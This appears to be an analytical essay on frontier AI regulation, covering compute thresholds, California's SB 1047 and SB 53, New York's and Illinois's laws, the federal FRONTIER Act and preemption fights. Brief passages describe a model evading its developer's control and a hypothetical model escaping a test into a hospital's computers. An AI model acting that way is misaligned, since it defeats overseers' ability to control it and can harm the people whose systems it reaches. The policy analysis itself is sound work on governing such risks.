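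The thresholds at least indicate who bears the burden. The guidelines include an image model that took 200,000 hours of computing on a single type of chip, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, its training cost $200,000. A model at the 10^25 line would take a hundred times as much computing, or $20 million on the same chips, so the expensive testing duties fall on companies that can spend millions on one training run. Testing that cost $1 million would add 5 per cent to the larger model's training cost, while paperwork that cost $20,000 would add 10 per cent to the image model's. The testing and paperwork costs are invented, but they show how the lighter duties could add proportionally more to a small company's costs than the stricter ones add to a large company's.

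The maximum fine can also be a larger share of sales for smaller companies. For a company with €10 billion in sales, 3 per cent is €300 million. A company with €50 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30 per cent of its sales, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

The AI Office is also short of resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a policy organisation, has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. In November it joined other groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much compute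 a company has used. At present, if a provider reported compute just below 10^25, outsiders would have little means of verifying the number.

Small companies would still face these costs if the EU dropped the duties on models. A European firm that sells a hiring tool will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, and it will need the model developer's documentation to do so.

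## American laws and bills on frontier developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so Americans first argued in state legislatures over which developers to cover. In February 2024, two months after European negotiators reached their compromise, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. The operations threshold was ten times the European one for systemic risk.

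The condition on cost would have narrowed the law's coverage as computing got cheaper. At the dollar an hour assumed for the European examples, 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million. If the price fell by more than half, the law would not cover a new model at the 10^26 threshold, even if it was no less capable than models covered earlier.

SB 1047 would have required the few developers it covered to write a safety plan before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill also put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Those companies would have had to identify customers using enough computing power to train a model covered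 by the bill.

### Newsom's objection

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it picked out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

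Newsom's first point is the case for use-based rules, which works for hospitals and hiring but works badly for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who asks a model for help with a virus is not using it in a setting that any regulator has marked as high-risk. His forecast about smaller models has held up better.

On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what frontier models can do. The experts published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put its recommendations into law.

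### Three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it uses the same compute threshold he had objected to. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. A *large* frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

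So California had made mistakes in identifying dangerous models less serious, but had not found a better way to identify them. If the threshold catches a harmless model, SB 53 requires its developer to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped the release.

Legislators added the revenue test late, first setting it at $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups and then raising it to $500 million in response to further opposition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that they made other concessions at the same stage, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Only the legislature can now change that definition, although the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor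 Gavin Newsom (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the two laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; computing providers; auditors | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
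| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and model reports | Published framework, registration with the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
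| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |

Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which resembles the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits matter more than higher fines would, because without audits a state mostly has to take a company's word that it follows its own framework.

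### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of the compute threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. It generally rises with a model's abilities and, unlike a test result, is available before training starts. Outsiders can also check it against records of the computers used.

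They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. On this view, SB 53 uses the threshold roughly as it should, while SB 1047 came closer to misusing it.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thought even this was too generous. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data can let a small model outperform a large one, and developers also improve models after the main training run. Much of this later work adds little to the compute total. She finds no good scientific justification for setting the threshold at 10^25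 or 10^26 in particular. If governments insist on thresholds, she recommends adjusting them to the models released each year and combining compute with other measures of risk.

One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3, whose version with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained the small model on far more text. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and the small Llama took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large change for models released less than a year apart.

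A first filter can tolerate some errors. If it catches a harmless model, the company runs some tests it could have skipped, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody is required to examine the model, so the later steps never happen. The value of Heim and Koessler's proposal therefore depends on how often the best models fall below the threshold, which neither side knew in 2024.

### Claude models below the line

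Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

If Kaplan counted compute as the laws do, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then some of the world's most capable models were not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the compute threshold is enough and Kaplan said "most", not "all". But SB 53's important duties cover only frontier models. Developers must report on each new one and address the risks of such models in a framework. California required neither for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic published safety reports on its models anyway,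 but another company could have chosen not to.

The gap is likely to widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. By then, a model with that ability would fall below even the European threshold.

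Legislators could lower the American threshold to 10^25, which would cover any of these Claude models that fall between the two thresholds. It would also cover many models that nobody now worries about. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to build models of that size, and each would have to do the paperwork. A fixed threshold therefore misses efficient new models while covering old designs that are merely big.

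Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it for the final training run and for the thousands of experiments that lead to a better method. Compute may therefore be more useful for identifying frontier companies than frontier models.

### Covering the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed something similar before Kaplan did. Their paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that the law should cover companies based on characteristics of the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. A covered company's duties would apply to its operations as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with unreleased models.

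Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, which regulates companies according to their research spending, has two clear advantages. A company cannot escape regulation by training more efficiently, since it usually spends the savings on more research. The approach also spares a small firm or university group that builds one large model cheaply. The main disadvantage is that a rich company isn't necessarily dangerous, while a small company's cheap model might be. The approach assumes that new dangers will appear first at the companies that spend the most, as has been true of hacking so far. It offers little protection once others can copy the ability for a fraction of the price.

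Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define frontier models by a combination of compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending, and exempt startups.

The leading federal bill is also a mixture. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties depend on which of three tiers it is in:

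- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents.
- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
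- A *very large* frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. An outside body licensed by the Commerce Department must assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

An earlier draft defined the upper tier by revenue alone, at $500 million a year. The change to spending only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company must meet a compute test to enter the lowest tier and can reach the other tiers only from there. The table applies the tests to three invented companies.

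| | Laboratory with no product | Efficient giant | Mid-sized company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of its largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| AI spending, past three years | $4 billion | $12 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Revenue, past three years | None | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue, last year | None | $15 billion | $700 million |
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Full duties |
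| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| A test of $1 billion in AI spending alone | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Neither the Californian law nor the federal bill applies to the efficient giant, even though it spends more on AI than the other two together. The laboratory can spend billions and still avoid the audit by selling nothing. A real company has had a similar plan. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, intending to release no product before superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that investors valued the company at $32 billion when its website had about 320 words.

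The bill would require a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and would let the official increase them but not lower them. Cheaper hardware may well be a reason to increase the compute threshold, because more harmless models will exceed it. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it, which the official could not do. Given Kaplan's statement, this restriction looks like the bill's most obvious mistake. Congress could correct it by replacing "increase" with "change", or by dropping the compute test for companies that meet the spending test.

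### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

The word "catastrophic" limits these laws as much as the thresholds do, because a covered company has to look mainly for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act defines one as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

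- give help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not count, because the harm must come from a "single incident". Unemployment, biased hiring and a fall in share prices would not count either. These exclusions are sensible in a law that singles out developers, because courts and industry regulators can deal with fraud and discrimination, at least in part, but cannot do much after a pandemic.

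The provision on help with cyber weapons was new in July. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered cyberattacks only if a model carried them out without meaningful oversight. Neither that clause nor the one on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would have covered a gang that used a model to write its attack software and then ran the attack itself. This was a large gap, given what Claude Mythos Preview could do by then.

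The definition also contains a loosely drafted version of marginal risk. One clause excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose model. A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. But the clause on weapons requires only that the help not be "publicly available". A company could argue that advice from a free open-weight model is publicly available, so its own model adds nothing. A court would probably read the two clauses together and reject this argument, but it would be safer to repeat the qualification in the weapons clause.

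The federal bill handles accidents during testing better than the European rules do, because it plainly covers development and internal use. It also improves on the reporting rules in California's SB 53 by requiring companies to report any loss of control of a frontier model. SB 53 requires such a report only if somebody dies or is hurt, so last summer's break-ins would not have been reportable as a loss of control.

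Its standard for acceptable risk is much harder to apply. The licensed assessor must decide whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose the assessor values the benefits at $50 billion and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 5 per cent. Few people would accept a limit that high for a power station. The calculation also needs the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can soundly estimate. A list of required precautions would be cruder, but an assessor could tell whether a company had taken them.

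### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried for more than a year to displace the state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, President Trump signed his December order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But an order can't repeal a state's statute, and California's took effect on schedule three weeks later.

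The White House then asked Congress to act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* gives its reasoning that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children. OpenAI suggested instead that Congress copy the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as "reverse federalism".

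Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would preempt, for three years, all state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". The legal institute LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

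The July bill preempts state rules on only three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause covers less than the June version did, a change that won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. But the new clause has no expiry date, so it would last longer than the June version.

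The preemption clause is also broader than the federal duties that would replace the state laws, because the duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, while the clause protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. If a Claude model below that threshold escaped from a test into a hospital's computers, the bill would not require Anthropic to report it and would forbid Illinois to require a report. States might keep some power over disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, and a state could argue that its rules for smaller models address other risks. The bill's wording on incidents leaves states less room. Congress could close the gap by preempting state rules only for the developers and models that the federal duties cover.

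### Who can stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and need fresh findings for each renewal. The company could demand a hearing before the department. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the order until it became final, so a model could be suspended for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

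Such a suspension would be severe, but more orderly than what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, say what would end the suspension and tell Congress within three days. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on such grounds in any other way, and export controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable. The compute threshold has an odd effect here too, because officials could still use the older, rougher powers against models below it.

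The bill that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October would have made government intervention harder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government would first have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) presents the 50-casualty figure as the company's own, but California had used it a year earlier and the House bill had used it in July.

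In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release, though its decision could be challenged in federal court. The bill would override state laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text by mid-September. A few days later, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards, and to let states go further.

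On 19 November, Rep. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The same day, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and allow the government to stop dangerous models in an emergency. It differs mainly in its treatment of the states. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says it would leave room for her state's own safeguards.

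### Special rules and fifty sets of them

Critics of state AI laws may object to any special rules for AI, or only to rules that differ between states. Dickinson and the American Enterprise Institute object to special rules wherever they come from. Others want a single set of special rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, Fortune (2025) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who praised the law but said federal standards remained important to prevent a patchwork. Congress could satisfy Clark by passing the FRONTIER Act, but Dickinson would consider that worse than the current state laws because it would impose special rules on AI nationwide. Dickinson would prefer a ban on state laws with no federal replacement, which would leave Clark without the standards he wanted.

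For frontier developers, the patchwork of state laws is so far more a worry than an actual burden, because the three states' laws are very similar. A company can write one framework that meets all of them, report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger, and hire an auditor for Illinois. The burden would grow if states set conflicting conditions for releasing a model. California may be moving in that direction. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the state published recommendations in November for its own baseline safety standards.

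Differing state laws are a much bigger burden for small firms that sell AI for hiring or lending than for frontier developers, because the small firms have fewer lawyers and must follow more states' rules on how AI is used. The FRONTIER Act would not help them, since it leaves those rules to the states and would give uniform law only to the handful of companies best able to cope with differing ones.

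There is still a good argument for regulating developers nationally. When a hospital in Ohio uses AI under Ohio's rules, California is largely unaffected. But a company trains one model for everybody, so if California forbade its release, people in Ohio would probably lose it too, without having voted for anyone who made the decision. The federal government also has the classified tests and the intelligence agencies. This supports a federal law on the most dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that states must stop asking companies for reports. Sending a report twice takes little effort, and state reporting rules have already given legislators elsewhere something to copy.

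### January 2027

Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then lapses. Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs before committees with new leaders. Democrats will have more say over which bills get a hearing, and Congress may be more receptive to the coalition's request for a federal floor. But Democrats are not united on this. Trahan sponsors a bill that preempts state law, and Klobuchar joined talks on another. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants to eliminate the state laws, can veto a floor.

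The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, just before the new Congress meets. Any federal bill that preempts them will then have to replace duties that companies are already carrying out.
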